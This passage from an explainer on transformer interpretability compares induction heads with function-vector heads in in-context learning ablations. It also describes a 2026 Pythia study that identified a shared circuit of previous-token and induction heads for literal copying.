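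Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15%. The function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers. But the two scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function-vector head would rank roughly 50th to 100th for induction, which is outside the top 2% (about 20 heads).

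This relationship matters for ablations, because removing the best induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads, which encode the task. The researchers therefore ran two versions of the experiment. In both, they replaced each removed head's output with its average. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads.

| Heads removed | Effect on learning from examples |
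|---|---|
| Top induction heads | More damage than random heads |
| Top function-vector heads | More damage than induction heads |
| Induction heads, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads | Similar to random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top 2% of induction heads | Still severe |

The gap between the last two rows grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

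This is good evidence that larger models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads, but weaker evidence that induction itself is unimportant. If a head performs both induction and the function-vector role, leaving it intact preserves both, so we can't tell from the experiment which one the tasks require. The remaining function-vector heads also tend to rank fairly high on induction.

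The result was reversed for the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no significant effect compared with removing random heads. This last result is surprising because induction heads accounted for nearly all of this measure in the small attention-only models of 2022. The lack of MLPs in those earlier models may explain the discrepancy, but the studies also used different ablations.

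Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that removing induction heads hurt models' performance on abstract pattern tasks, which seems to conflict with these findings. Yin and Steinhardt also saw performance drop when they removed induction heads without sparing any that were also function-vector heads, and they think earlier studies attributed the effects of these overlapping heads to induction. That probably explains part of the difference, and the tasks may explain some of the rest. Recognizing a pattern in the prompt could depend more on matching earlier text than producing an answer that isn't in the prompt does. Induction heads could then be essential for some pattern tasks but matter little for many others.

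During training, many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, while no head changed in the opposite direction. A head's label can therefore become outdated as training continues. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. To test this, we would have to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still developed.

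### A shared core for copying

The mechanism from small models carries over much better for literal copying. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency ranges or from a mixture of all four.

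For each of these five conditions, the researchers ran an automated search on three sets of prompts. The search removed connections between heads and MLPs if replacing the information they carried hardly changed the prediction. The researchers then looked for connections that appeared in all five conditions.

Previous-token heads were over-represented in this core in every model, with odds of being in it 3.7 to 14.4 times those of other heads. The result for induction heads depends on how we identify them. When the labels were based on several attention scores, induction heads were over-represented only in the three largest models. When the rule was simply that the head attends from the final position to the target, they were over-represented in every model except the smallest, and all 25 heads that met this rule in Pythia 1.4B were in the core. Heads that attend mainly to the first token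 were under-represented.

Heads that attended to the target also had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. Pythia's rotary encoding makes any single composition score approximate, but the weights and attention patterns support the same account, as they did in the two-layer models.

This part of the study tests only copying, and the labelled heads don't fully explain even that. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was only about 12% when the researchers kept the connections in the core and replaced the information in all the others. Restoring every outgoing connection from the same heads and MLPs raised it to about 97%. So even if we have found the right heads, we may be missing most of the connections that make them work.

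Identifying exactly those connections is also difficult. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the connections found for a given condition appeared in all three searches, yet the resulting circuits worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many different sets of connections can support the same computation, and recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear most often.
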